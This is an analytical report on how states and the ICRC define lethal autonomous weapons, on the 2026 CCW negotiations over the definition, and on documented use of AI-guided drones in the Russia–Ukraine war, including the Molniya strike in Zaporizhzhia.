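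Taddeo and Blanchard objected in 2022 that AI systems had no such cognitive abilities and were very unlikely to gain them. The second claim now looks less secure, because companies are already marketing what Just Security describes as "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions in several steps. Whether such an agent understands a commander's intent depends partly on what "understand" means. A definition that requires abilities machines lack may come to cover real systems as machines improve, even if its wording stays the same. It would still exclude a cheap drone that can recognize the shape of a tank but cannot understand why anyone wants the tank destroyed.

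Britain has since dropped the definition, and in 2024 its Ministry of Defence declined to adopt any official definition of autonomous weapons.

In a 2016 paper, France defined autonomous weapons by a "total absence of human supervision", with no communication or control link to the military chain of command. It said such a weapon would most likely teach itself, because nobody could program every situation in advance, and would therefore be unpredictable. France later distinguished two categories. It would ban fully autonomous lethal systems, which operate outside any human chain of command, and regulate partially autonomous ones, which keep humans in command. The threshold for a ban is still high, but France's approach now also covers weapons below it.

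Germany's 2020 definition resembles the French ban category. It covers weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". This seems to leave out any munition that a person decides to launch, since that decision involves a human.

China's 2018 paper set out five characteristics of a LAWS:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
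- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The paper listed these as basic characteristics and did not limit the list to five, so a weapon presumably needs all of them. The Harpy lacks at least two, since it attacks only radars and does not evolve. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate effect, makes a ban almost redundant, because international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that strike indiscriminately.

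Taddeo and Blanchard compare this with a 2011 definition from the People's Liberation Army, which they take from the researcher Elsa Kania. It describes a weapon that uses AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". A loitering munition with modern recognition software could meet that definition. Chinese diplomats presented theirs, which almost no weapon could meet, seven years later.

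China revised its position in a 2022 working paper that separated unacceptable systems from acceptable ones. The five characteristics now describe the unacceptable group. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous if they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with IHL. The "at any time" condition could be hard to meet for a munition that loses its radio link in flight, but China has not explained how it would apply to one.

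Russia's working papers for the GGE describe a LAWS as an unmanned technical means, other than ordnance, that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The exclusion of ordnance could be the most important part of this definition, because a loitering munition is both an uncrewed aircraft and a warhead that destroys itself on impact. If Russia counts it as ordnance, no degree of autonomy would make it a LAWS. The exclusion may cover the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition, according to Just Security.

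Two other definitions in Taddeo and Blanchard's comparison fall between the extremes. The 2017 Dutch definition covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, which fits the Harpy well. But it also requires that nobody can stop the attack after launch, so a Harpy with an abort link would fall outside the definition, even if jamming made the link useless in practice. Norway's 2017 definition, which it called provisional, covers weapons that search for, identify and attack targets with no operator intervening. It excludes highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within tight limits of space and time.

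Israel told the CCW in 2018 that it is always people who use weapons and make the decisions, so nobody should describe a LAWS as "deciding" anything. This argument is about vocabulary and offers no test for distinguishing a Harpy from a rifle.

### The definitions side by side

Most of these texts do not mention particular types of munition, so many entries in the last column are inferences from the wording.

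| Definition | Term that does the sorting | Threshold | Supervised weapons | Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | "partial or full replacement of a human" | Very low | Probably covered | Probably covers searching munitions and perhaps some homing missiles |
| ICRC | Selects and applies force | Low | Covered | Covers searching munitions, but not missiles sent against a chosen target |
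| United States, 2023 | "select" | Low | Covered, with many defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Covers searching munitions; fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous; mines are outside the directive |
| Norway, 2017 | No operator intervening | Middle | Existing defences with tight limits left out | Depends on limits of area and time |
| Netherlands, 2017 | "cannot be stopped" | Middle | Left out if the supervisor can stop the attack | Covers searching munitions that nobody can abort |
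| United Kingdom, 2011–2018 | "higher-level intent" | High | A person may be present, but the machine must understand intent | Leaves out munitions that only match a target profile |
| France, 2016 | "total absence of human supervision" | High | Left out | Leaves out all munitions then in existence |
| Germany, 2020 | "completely exclude the human factor" | High | Left out | Probably leaves out any munition that a person decides to launch |
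| Russia | "other than ordnance" | High | Left out if supervision counts as involvement | Leaves out ordnance |
| China, 2018 (since 2022, its unacceptable class) | Five characteristics together | Very high | Left out if anyone can stop the weapon | Leaves out munitions that attack only a set type of target |

The order would change if only loitering munitions were considered. The Russian text might then set the highest threshold, because it excludes ordnance however advanced its software becomes, while a sufficiently capable munition could meet the British test.

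### What governments gain from the threshold

A government that sets a high threshold for autonomy can oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it owns. Taddeo and Blanchard make this point about China, which supported a ban on using LAWS but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover less autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 similarly argued that Britain could sound progressive by saying it had "no plans to develop or acquire such weapons" without restricting any weapon it might actually build.

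These are inferences about motive, and other explanations are possible. Taddeo and Blanchard also cite research in which Chinese military officials voice concern about the aggressive use of AI. A government can sincerely share that concern and still prefer a definition that requires it to give up nothing. The difference between China's military and diplomatic definitions supports the more suspicious reading but does not prove it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted in the same comparison, predicted that political and strategic motives would drive the debate over definitions on both sides, which is a sensible expectation about states in general but not evidence about any one of them.

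The Ministry of Defence has explained why Britain has no definition. It argued in 2024 that definitions can lead to legal instruments restricting certain systems, which would put national defence interests at risk. Russia has also given a reason for resisting a preventive ban. It told the CCW that LAWS were a wide and complex class of weapons of which humanity's understanding was still "rather approximate". Russia weakens this argument by defining the class so broadly itself.

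A definition with a high threshold can set limits before engineers build the weapons, and governments may find it easier to ban something that none of them yet relies on. Taddeo and Blanchard acknowledge the first advantage but think the disadvantage is greater, because people debate imaginary machines and overlook existing ones. The war in Ukraine has strengthened their objection, since a definition limited to self-teaching weapons is of little use to an army deciding what its current drones may attack.

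In 2016, the ICRC explained that it uses a low threshold because a definition that includes some existing weapons lets governments examine what makes those weapons legally and ethically acceptable, then apply the lessons to new ones. A low threshold also suits states that expect to face these weapons without owning many. This motive is inferred, and few diplomats would state it openly.

The United States does own such weapons, so its low threshold needs a different explanation. Part of the explanation is the directive's aim of reducing failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets, since a broad definition helps the Pentagon catch risky designs early. It is also fairly safe to infer that the Pentagon can accept a broad definition because it controls the consequences. Its own officials conduct the reviews, grant the waivers and can rewrite the exemptions. The same breadth would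 be far riskier for Washington in Geneva, where the consequences could one day include a prohibition it cannot waive. The exclusion sentence would reduce that risk by keeping most of the semi-autonomous class out of a future instrument.

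## Four views on whether the definitions fit

Several governments regard the exclusion sentence as the main fault in paragraph 25, although none objected strongly enough to block the report. Governments still disagree about whether the paragraph describes the right weapons. They made most of their arguments at two meetings on 31 August 2026, according to United Nations transcripts. They were discussing drafts, so some of their complaints do not apply to the adopted wording.

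Governments that disagree about the characterization have supported the same draft as a basis for negotiations. That morning, Brazil read out a statement for nearly 40 parties calling the June draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. France, Bulgaria and Sweden, which think the characterization fits, joined it, as did Ireland, Pakistan and Mexico, which think it leaves out too much. Automated Decision Research reports that 42 countries had backed a similar statement in September 2025, and that more than 70 states supported the work as a basis for negotiations a year later. A government could find the paragraph flawed and still prefer it to no text.

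### A definition based on functions

A treaty can define a weapon by its physical properties or by what it does. The Convention on Cluster Munitions relies heavily on the number and weight of the submunitions, but paragraph 25 relies on whether a weapon can identify, select and engage a target by itself. A weapon that can do all three still meets the definition if it has a new airframe, sensor or type of software.

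France told the group that a characterization should be broad, technologically neutral and able to keep up with later developments. It added that IHL would still govern the use of any weapon left out. Sweden called the draft "fit for purpose" because it focused on autonomy in the critical combat functions. In the afternoon, according to the second United Nations transcript, Bulgaria praised the text as "functional and technology agnostic" and expected it to stay valid as technology changed. Nigeria, an observer because it is not a party to the convention, also valued the text's technological neutrality.

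Chile added that the characterization is not limited to systems that use artificial intelligence. A munition that compares radar signals with a stored list can therefore qualify, as can one that runs a neural network.

The idea of focusing on functions had been around for years. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, recommended it after the GGE's first formal meeting in November 2017, which was spent mostly on disagreements over how to define autonomy. The ICRC had proposed a functional definition even earlier. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written just before the August session, called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope.

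A functional definition still depends on how states interpret its words, and Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* points out that they understand "human control", "intervention" and "lethality" differently. Two governments could agree on every technical fact about a drone but disagree about whether a person had intervened. In his EJIL:Talk! post, Sari calls the adopted formula a mixed success because it describes these weapons in detail but leaves open key questions that he expects to return in any negotiations. Even Sweden's endorsement rested partly on subparagraph (c), which lets states add or remove types of system later. The functions in the definition may well still apply after several generations of drones, but some of the paragraph's supporters already expect to revise the rest of its wording.

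### The weapons it leaves out

Pakistan told the morning meeting that the group had worried most about weapons that people give a broad target profile and release into an area, where the machine selects which objects within the profile to hit and when. Pakistan feared that the exclusion sentence would exempt these weapons. Commanders usually define a group of targets by its characteristics, so if such a group counted as "specific", the exclusion would cancel the rule that setting characteristics alone does not exempt a weapon.

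Ireland thought the exclusion sentence created a loophole for weapons that travel far or fly for a long time after their crews have assessed the target. Mexico wanted a broad characterization and opposed any test based on lethality or design because, it said, such a test would exclude a whole range of autonomous weapons.

Norway gave the fullest account of how the text had narrowed. Earlier wording had covered weapons that either identified or selected targets, and Norway made what it called a big concession by accepting that a weapon must do both. It could accept this because subparagraph (a) made clear that a weapon stays in the category when an operator sets its target parameters. Then the exclusion sentence narrowed the scope again. Norway would have included even some weapons whose operators had chosen the specific target, if those weapons could run for a very long time or over a wide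 area, and let the later rules govern how armies may use them. It called the June draft "a marked step back", although it could more or less live with the result.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots told the group that the paragraph was workable, though there was a risk that states would read it too restrictively. It was more concerned about what was missing from the rest of the elements, above all a rule on autonomous weapons that target people.

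Pakistan's objection has lost much of its force. On 31 August it asked for the record to show that a group defined only by target characteristics is not a specific group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded nearly the same understanding on 4 September, when he said that choosing a category or class of targets does not exclude a system from the definition. As long as governments accept his oral explanation, the definition covers the munitions that Pakistan described.

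His explanation doesn't address the case Norway and Ireland had in mind, a weapon that searches for hours for a single target its crew has properly chosen. The definition excludes such a weapon, however long it searches, unless the adopted text kept a phrase about timing.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the rolling text would also not cover AI decision-support systems, which advise people but do not release weapons. Israel has reportedly used such systems to inform targeting decisions in Gaza. Some participants have argued that this software raises similar concerns and falls within the GGE's mandate, which refers to technologies "in the area of" autonomous weapons. Definitions that require a LAWS to be able to engage a target would have to change to include this software.

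### The weapons it takes in

Other governments worry that the definitions could cover weapons nobody set out to regulate. Czechia argued that air defences and vehicle protection systems have very little time to react to an incoming threat, and that they defend civilians and critical infrastructure as well as troops. A soldier who had to approve each shot might approve it too late.

India accepted that a narrow characterization would have loopholes, but warned that an expansive one would distract states from the systems they most wanted to regulate. It feared that a test based on the moment of engagement would cover trigger-based weapons and cruise missiles whose targets people already know. It was also concerned about civilian industry, because the components the text mentions are not weapons in themselves and, India said, have more peaceful uses than military ones. It asked for a separate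 paragraph to protect civilian research and access to the technology.

The group's mandate covers emerging technologies, and China argued that these should not include long-existing weapons or conventional weapons that international law already regulates. It wanted to delete the sentence about people who set potential targets because that sentence might cover ordinary missiles. Israel was concerned that weapons use a great deal of outside information, and that under a loose description the sources of that information could count as parts of a weapon system.

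Czechia's worry has a basis in the adopted text, which contains no exemption for defensive weapons. But Chile told the group that including a system in the definition does not mean states should prohibit it. Norway thought covering close-in defensive guns and some fire-and-forget munitions would do no harm, because these weapons raise no particular concerns about human control.

The ICRC has proposed stricter rules that would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A battery that shoots down incoming missiles would meet that limit. It would also have to be tested and predictable, but its owners presumably want that already. The limit would be much harder to meet for a weapon that attacks ordinary trucks, since a truck is a military objective only while someone uses it for military purposes.

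The states that feared a broad definition kept the exclusion sentence and gained the mention of loss of life, but did not get a test based on design. The parts of paragraph 25 that delegations discussed on the last day do not include India's request about civilian technology. Türkiye, however, stated for the record that day that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code.

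### Weapons that already met the definition

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof drew a different conclusion from the same overlap with old weapons. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), she argued that if an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets by itself, armed forces were already using them. The Harpy and the CAPTOR mine are examples. Most writers at the time treated autonomous weapons as a future technology.

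Crootof concluded that these weapons could not be inherently unlawful as a class if armed forces could use some of them lawfully. She also concluded that a complete ban was unlikely to succeed because states had already adopted the weapons, so lawyers should concentrate on regulation.

Governments have answered this kind of argument in several ways, though not always in response to Crootof. Some defined autonomous weapons so as to exclude the old ones, as France did in 2016 and Norway in 2017. China was still asking for a similar exclusion in August 2026. But a cheap drone that searches for the shape of a tank has more in common with the Harpy than with the self-teaching machine in France's definition, so a definition that excludes the Harpy may easily exclude the drone too.

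Others accept that some older weapons count as autonomous weapons and don't see this as a problem. The ICRC has long studied existing weapons to learn which limits make autonomy acceptable, and Norway's remarks about defensive guns follow the same reasoning. On this view, Crootof was right about the definition, and her conclusion that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful does not rule out banning some of them.

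Brazil's remarks on 31 August suggest a better reply. Brazil said that today's fire-and-forget weapons operate only briefly, so their operators have a fair idea of the circumstances of the strike. A munition that can loiter for hours or days may strike after those circumstances have changed. Decades of lawful use of fire-and-forget weapons are therefore weak evidence about loitering munitions. Crootof's evidence shows that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful, but not that armies can safely relax the limits under which they used the older weapons.

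How many old weapons qualify also depends on the meaning of "select". Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among existing autonomous weapons because a trigger sets them off without human help. Crootof's stricter definition required a weapon to act on conclusions drawn from information it had gathered. A mine that explodes under any sufficient weight hardly does that. If such a mine counts as selecting a target, the class becomes so large that classifying modern drones as autonomous explains very little about them.

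### Control before the moment of attack

These arguments all assume that it matters a good deal which weapons belong in the class. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, thought the debate had become too absorbed in terminology. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that people who want meaningful human control should look at how armed forces control their weapons in practice. Many people share that control at different stages, rather than one operator holding it at one moment. Commanders set objectives, staffs develop and check targets, planners choose weapons and estimate their effects, and crews carry out the mission.

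A pilot might release a satellite-guided bomb through thick cloud, at coordinates that a planning staff prepared the day before. The pilot never sees the target and cannot check it. Anyone who looked only at the pilot and the bomb might conclude that nobody was in control, although dozens of people may have examined the target beforehand. By contrast, an FPV pilot who sees the target clearly and marks it in two seconds may have had no staff work to rely on. Sari's account of targeting in NATO doctrine, which involves many separate decisions, supports Ekelhof's description.

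Ukraine took a related position in Geneva. It said that responsibility for complying with IHL cannot pass to machines, but that judgment and control "are not absolute" and serve the purpose of compliance, including the protection of civilians. It also argued that rules must reflect realistic combat, because they will be effective only if states are ready to accept them. It later added that IHL deliberately leaves fundamental notions such as violence and collateral damage undefined. People apply such notions case by case, with common sense. Ukraine has an obvious interest in flexible rules, since it depends heavily on drones that must keep working when jamming cuts their links, but this does not make its point about acceptance wrong.

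The United Kingdom, which has no official definition, also emphasized people. It told the group that the human exercises judgment and legal agency, and that states place measures of control around their systems. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* reports signs of agreement that the critical factor for regulation is the type and degree of human control over a weapon while it operates. This is a narrower idea of control than Ekelhof's, because much of the control she describes takes place before launch.

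The main weakness of this argument is that every weapon has planners and programmers, so if they can provide enough control, almost any weapon is under human control. Cameroon objected that human design and programming are not enough to establish meaningful control at the moment force is used. Cuba argued that even choosing a specific target during planning does not guarantee control in a changing environment. Good planning can make up for an operator's absence only if the plan still fits the situation when the weapon strikes.

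Rules on how autonomous weapons are used also need a definition of those weapons. The title of the DIIS brief suggests that states which fail to define these weapons will fail to regulate them, and the ICRC calls the characterization the foundation for every provision that follows. An army can't follow a rule that limits how long an autonomous weapon may search unless it knows which of its weapons are autonomous. States could avoid defining autonomous weapons only by writing rules for all weapons, which IHL already provides.

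The drafting history still gives Ekelhof's side some support. States guarded the characterization closely while the text lost important rules. An earlier version of the rolling text limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC says that the removal of this limit, together with the lack of any ban on weapons that target people, significantly undermines the elements. On 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript, In den Bosch also deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the loss of its provisions on manufacturing and other matters. These deletions did not change which weapons count as LAWS, but together they removed much of the protection that civilians might have gained from rules on those weapons.

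### Does the description have to be watertight?

Pakistan also separates describing a weapon from regulating it, but for a different purpose. It told the group that the characterization does not prohibit, permit or require anything, because the legal consequences belong in other paragraphs. States had sometimes acted as though they had to perfect every word before they could agree on anything else. Pakistan thought this was unnecessary and impossible, since no instrument under the convention had begun with a perfect description of its subject. It expected negotiators and armed forces to refine the wording over time.

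Ireland agreed that the search for a watertight characterization before negotiations was "futile", and doubted that the right language existed. Switzerland stressed that paragraph 25 was a working text, not the final scope clause of an instrument. The practical case for this position is strong, because drones change faster than diplomats can draft definitions, and a group that waited for perfect wording might never get to negotiating the rules.

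But a description that covers too much is easier to correct than one that covers too little. Negotiators can write lighter rules for air defences or exempt them, whereas later rules will not apply to weapons the description leaves out. Norway argued that a ceiling is hard to change once states have set it, and that narrowing a definition later is easier than broadening it. Pakistan itself warned against a search for precision that would leave dangerous systems permanently outside the rules, so the imprecision it accepted was that of including too much.

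India and China have reason to see the opposite risk, because in a forum that works by consensus, one party can also block the exemption that a defensive weapon needs. A government that accepts a broad description now must trust the others to agree to reasonable exemptions later, and few governments like to do that with weapons they depend on.

The convention's history offers little encouragement to anyone who expects states to refine a definition after adopting it. Protocol III, which India mentioned, covers incendiary weapons "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. States have argued for years about what that phrase leaves out, but it has stayed in the protocol since its adoption in 1980. Pakistan is right that an imperfect definition did not prevent a treaty, but it is less clear that practice improved the definition afterwards.

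The case for fixing paragraph 25 later also depended on negotiations following soon. The parties have since declined to authorize them, and Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, counts 13 years of UN talks without binding rules. By the time states return to the wording, governments, lawyers and manufacturers may have become used to the provisional text.

### Where the views part

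People who hold these views can agree on what a drone did and still classify it differently. Their disagreements come down to five questions:

1. If a pilot marks a target and the drone finishes the attack alone, is the drone an autonomous weapon or a guided one?
2. When a munition searches an area, how precisely must people define its targets before the choice counts as theirs?
3. When several machines share the work of an attack, which of them belong to the weapon system?
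4. If a drone uses commercial parts and software that its owner can change, what is it "capable of"?
5. How should a definition that mentions loss of life treat weapons that people aim at machines?

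## What the weapons in use do, and how well it is documented

By late 2026, Ukrainian and Russian drones routinely finished attacks on targets that a person had marked. There is also fairly good evidence that both armies have sent drones to find a target near a place people had chosen. Most of that evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, though, and no reliable count of such attacks has appeared.

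### Can do, and was used to do

Many of these drones can attack with or without a pilot, so a drone's capabilities don't show whether a pilot controlled it in a particular strike. Video of the impact rarely shows this either, because a good pilot and good software can produce much the same dive. A drone that flies through jamming may also have no targeting software. Molloy notes in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study for the Australian Army, that some drones trail a fibre-optic control cable, which jammers cannot affect.

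Makers of targeting software know it best, but they are also selling it. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, says its model can identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Hipp demonstrated this with pictures of vehicles, each with a percentage above it, so the figure seems to be the software's confidence in a match rather than the share of matches that were correct. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see, including tanks in open fields.

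Official figures can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that an interceptor drone had automated 95% of the process from launch to kill, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). If the operator's click approved the target, the remaining 5% included the step that matters most to a definition of autonomous weapons.

Ukrainian soldiers know which switch they pressed, but security rules allow them to give only a first name or call sign, so outsiders can seldom check their accounts. Wreckage is harder to dispute, and it can show which sensors and computer a drone carried and sometimes what its software was for. It rarely shows what the software did in the last seconds of flight. The people who examine it usually belong to the side the drone attacked.

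### Drones that finish an attack

Terminal guidance is the best documented of the automated functions, partly because a reporter has watched tests of it. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) also reconstructs one attack in detail. A Ukrainian pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, were trying to hit a Russian drone team in a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. Lipa had a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed on the building, and Lipa flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down, continued without it and exploded against an outside wall, but nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

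The Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet, and pilots told the newspaper that they had flown thousands more since. In March 2026, soldiers in Lipa and Bober's unit, the Khartia Brigade, said that the drone's AI can pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and hit it, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Their statement does not establish that a Bumblebee has ever chosen its own target in combat, because "without a pilot" could describe what happened at Borysivka, where the crew chose the building and then lost contact.

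Other companies sell the function as a module that crews attach to an existing drone. The reporter watched a test of one such module, Underdog, made by NORDA Dynamics. A pilot placed a cursor on a moving car and let go of the controls. The drone dived at the car, and the pilot took over again just before impact. They repeated this for half an hour, and none of the driver's turns made the drone lose the car. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, a clear view and one vehicle to follow. Early versions could steer the last 400 metres of an attack, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could steer the last 2,000. The company lists artillery pieces, trucks, mobile radars and a tank among the module's early hits, and says it had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units by the end of 2025.

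TFL-1 is a similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. In September 2025 the company and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest makers of FPV drones, announced mass production of drones with built-in terminal guidance, according to *The Fourth Law*, a profile of the company. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, expected most frontline drones to have similar systems within six to nine months. The company has said it shipped thousands of modules but declines to give a more exact figure.

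In all these cases the pilot still chooses the target, although software may notice it first. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), a Radio Svoboda report from autumn 2026, quotes an enthusiastic user who says that a pilot may not see a target that the AI has already spotted from a kilometre away and boxed on the screen. The headline goes further than the quotation, because a box on the screen shows that the software identified something but not who decided to attack it.

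### How common AI guidance is

Judging by published figures, AI guidance seems to have spread quickly from a very small base. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. That is equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year.

Molloy reports that by 2025 Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year. NORDA's 50,000 modules would be enough to equip about one in ninety of them. Other companies' modules would raise that share by an unknown amount, and a module delivered to a unit is not necessarily used in an attack. At the end of 2025, The New York Times reported that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

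*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and to spring 2026 on longer-range "middle strike" drones. The article appeared in July, a month after the deadline in Azhnyuk's forecast. It supports the forecast that AI targeting would spread, but it doesn't give the share of drones that use it, so the claim about "most frontline drones" remains unproven.

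Commanders have a strong reason to want autonomous navigation. CSIS reported that it raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, so that crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two sets of figures agree, but both come from the same research among officials and manufacturers. CSIS also noted that precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point on the target. Some of those hits might therefore count as misses for a pilot aiming at a specific part of the target, such as a tank's engine.

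### The Hornet

The Hornet is the weapon with the highest reported use of AI. It is a fixed-wing loitering munition made by Perennial Autonomy, the American company that Schmidt founded and that also makes the Bumblebee. On 2 September 2026, a defence source told Janes, a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) also puts the Hornet's range at more than 200 kilometres.

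More than 10,000 Hornets in three months is over 3,300 a month. Molloy puts Ukraine's total drone use at an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025, so the Hornet would account for less than 2% of it if total use has not fallen. That is a small share, but still a very large number of AI-guided attacks. Both Janes figures come from one unnamed person, but they are consistent with President Zelensky's statement in May that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April, as reported in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026).

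What "AI guidance and targeting" means in practice is less certain. Janes' reference work describes an optical system capable of autonomously detecting, tracking and engaging targets. Modern Ghana says only that the Hornet can "apparently" pilot itself over occupied territory. The most detailed description, from Ukraine's defence ministry, covers middle-strike drones in general. As summarised in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map, where onboard software takes over. The software looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a valid target, locks on and steers the drone into its dive.

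The ministry's account does not mention a person approving the marked target. If the Hornet usually works without that approval, thousands of drones in the summer of 2026 chose which truck to hit within an area that people had assigned. But the ministry did not rule out approval, and an operator whose link still works might give it. There is good evidence that most Hornets finish the attack themselves, but the evidence that they also pick the target is only suggestive.

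A security source told the Russian state news agency Tass, also on 2 September, that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes by themselves, while some, especially those sent against high-value targets, remain under active control. Russian and Ukrainian accounts therefore both describe flight without a pilot, which is useful because the two sides rarely agree. However, the use of a pre-programmed route does not establish who selects the target.

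### Russian drones with machine vision

Russian developers have made similar claims, and most of the documented functions begin after a person has chosen a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, covers the Tyuvik, a light attack drone whose developers announced serial production in May 2025. The developers say the Tyuvik strikes autonomously after an operator has determined the target. The institute also mentions the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, as a drone with machine vision that Ukraine hoped to match. Hipp, whose company has collected data from munitions made by the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA, says their AI keeps getting better. None of this establishes that a Lancet has selected a target without its operator.

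Accounts of the V2U drone are harder to reconcile. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that it could use AI to search for and select targets. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes a Ukrainian analyst who says the V2U's machine vision is for terminal targeting and works much like a self-guiding warhead. Both descriptions could be true, because software that recognizes a truck well enough to follow it can often recognize one well enough to find it, although finding a truck in a wide landscape is much harder than following one that somebody has already pointed out.

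The same analyst describes the AI-equipped Shahed similarly. An ordinary Shahed flies to stored coordinates. With machine vision, it can correct its course onto a target even without satellite navigation, a function analysts compare to a missile's seeker. Homing in the last part of the flight is therefore the better documented function for both drones, while independent target selection is an official Ukrainian claim about the V2U.

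### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The strongest public evidence that a drone was sent to pick its own target comes from a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone called a Molniya hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage believe that people programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and left its software to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

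Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the steps that led the investigators to this conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The one that killed the three people was flying with about five others, and none of them was transmitting. That rules out a pilot, and it also rules out control through the mobile phone network, which Molloy says a growing number of drones use, because a phone modem would have transmitted too. It does not rule out a drone flying to fixed coordinates, which would not have transmitted either.

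Ukrainian officials then opened the software, which the Russians had not encrypted, and found terrain images for navigation. They also said they could tell from the code which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognize and attack. This is the only evidence that bears directly on target selection, and it depends on the account of the officials who read the code.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the onboard minicomputer "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, though the code seems to be stronger proof. Nvidia, which makes the computer, confirmed the model from photographs, but investigators have found the same model in several other Russian weapons, including some that apparently use it only for the last part of the flight.

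The reporters photographed wreckage from two other drones, but Meduza points out that the article does not show wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians. That drone also crashed before it reached the gas station. The investigators can say what it was meant to do there, but nobody has shown that its software had already found a tank when it hit the wall. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. That description is accurate, but it does not mean that the software selected these three people as targets.

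Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and Meduza's article repeat the finding, but both rely on the New York Times investigation, so they add no independent confirmation.

It is also uncertain how many such drones Russia has launched. Ukraine says that the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May, and officials described several waves of attacks on gas stations and military recruitment centres. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reports that three days before the deadly strike, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" said Russia was already using the autonomous Molniya there on a mass scale. Kramer's sources described an experimental system and trials. The two descriptions may refer to the same attacks, since a trial can involve many drones, but neither source gives a number.

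### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said in July 2026 that a drone with no radio link to a pilot had chosen its own targets in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. Kramer (2026) reports in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the weapon was not yet in mass production. According to Meduza, no one has reported deaths from these attacks.

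Fedorov's statement is good evidence because he is a senior official describing his own side's use of a weapon that many governments want to restrict. But he is also the weapon's keenest promoter, and in the same interview he named it among the technologies he might like to work on if he moved to the private sector. He did not say how many strikes the drone had made, what they hit or how often it chose correctly.

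The evidence for the other Ukrainian case is much weaker. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test in which ten drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and became public only on 10 June 2026. If the developer's account is confirmed, such drones killed people two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike.

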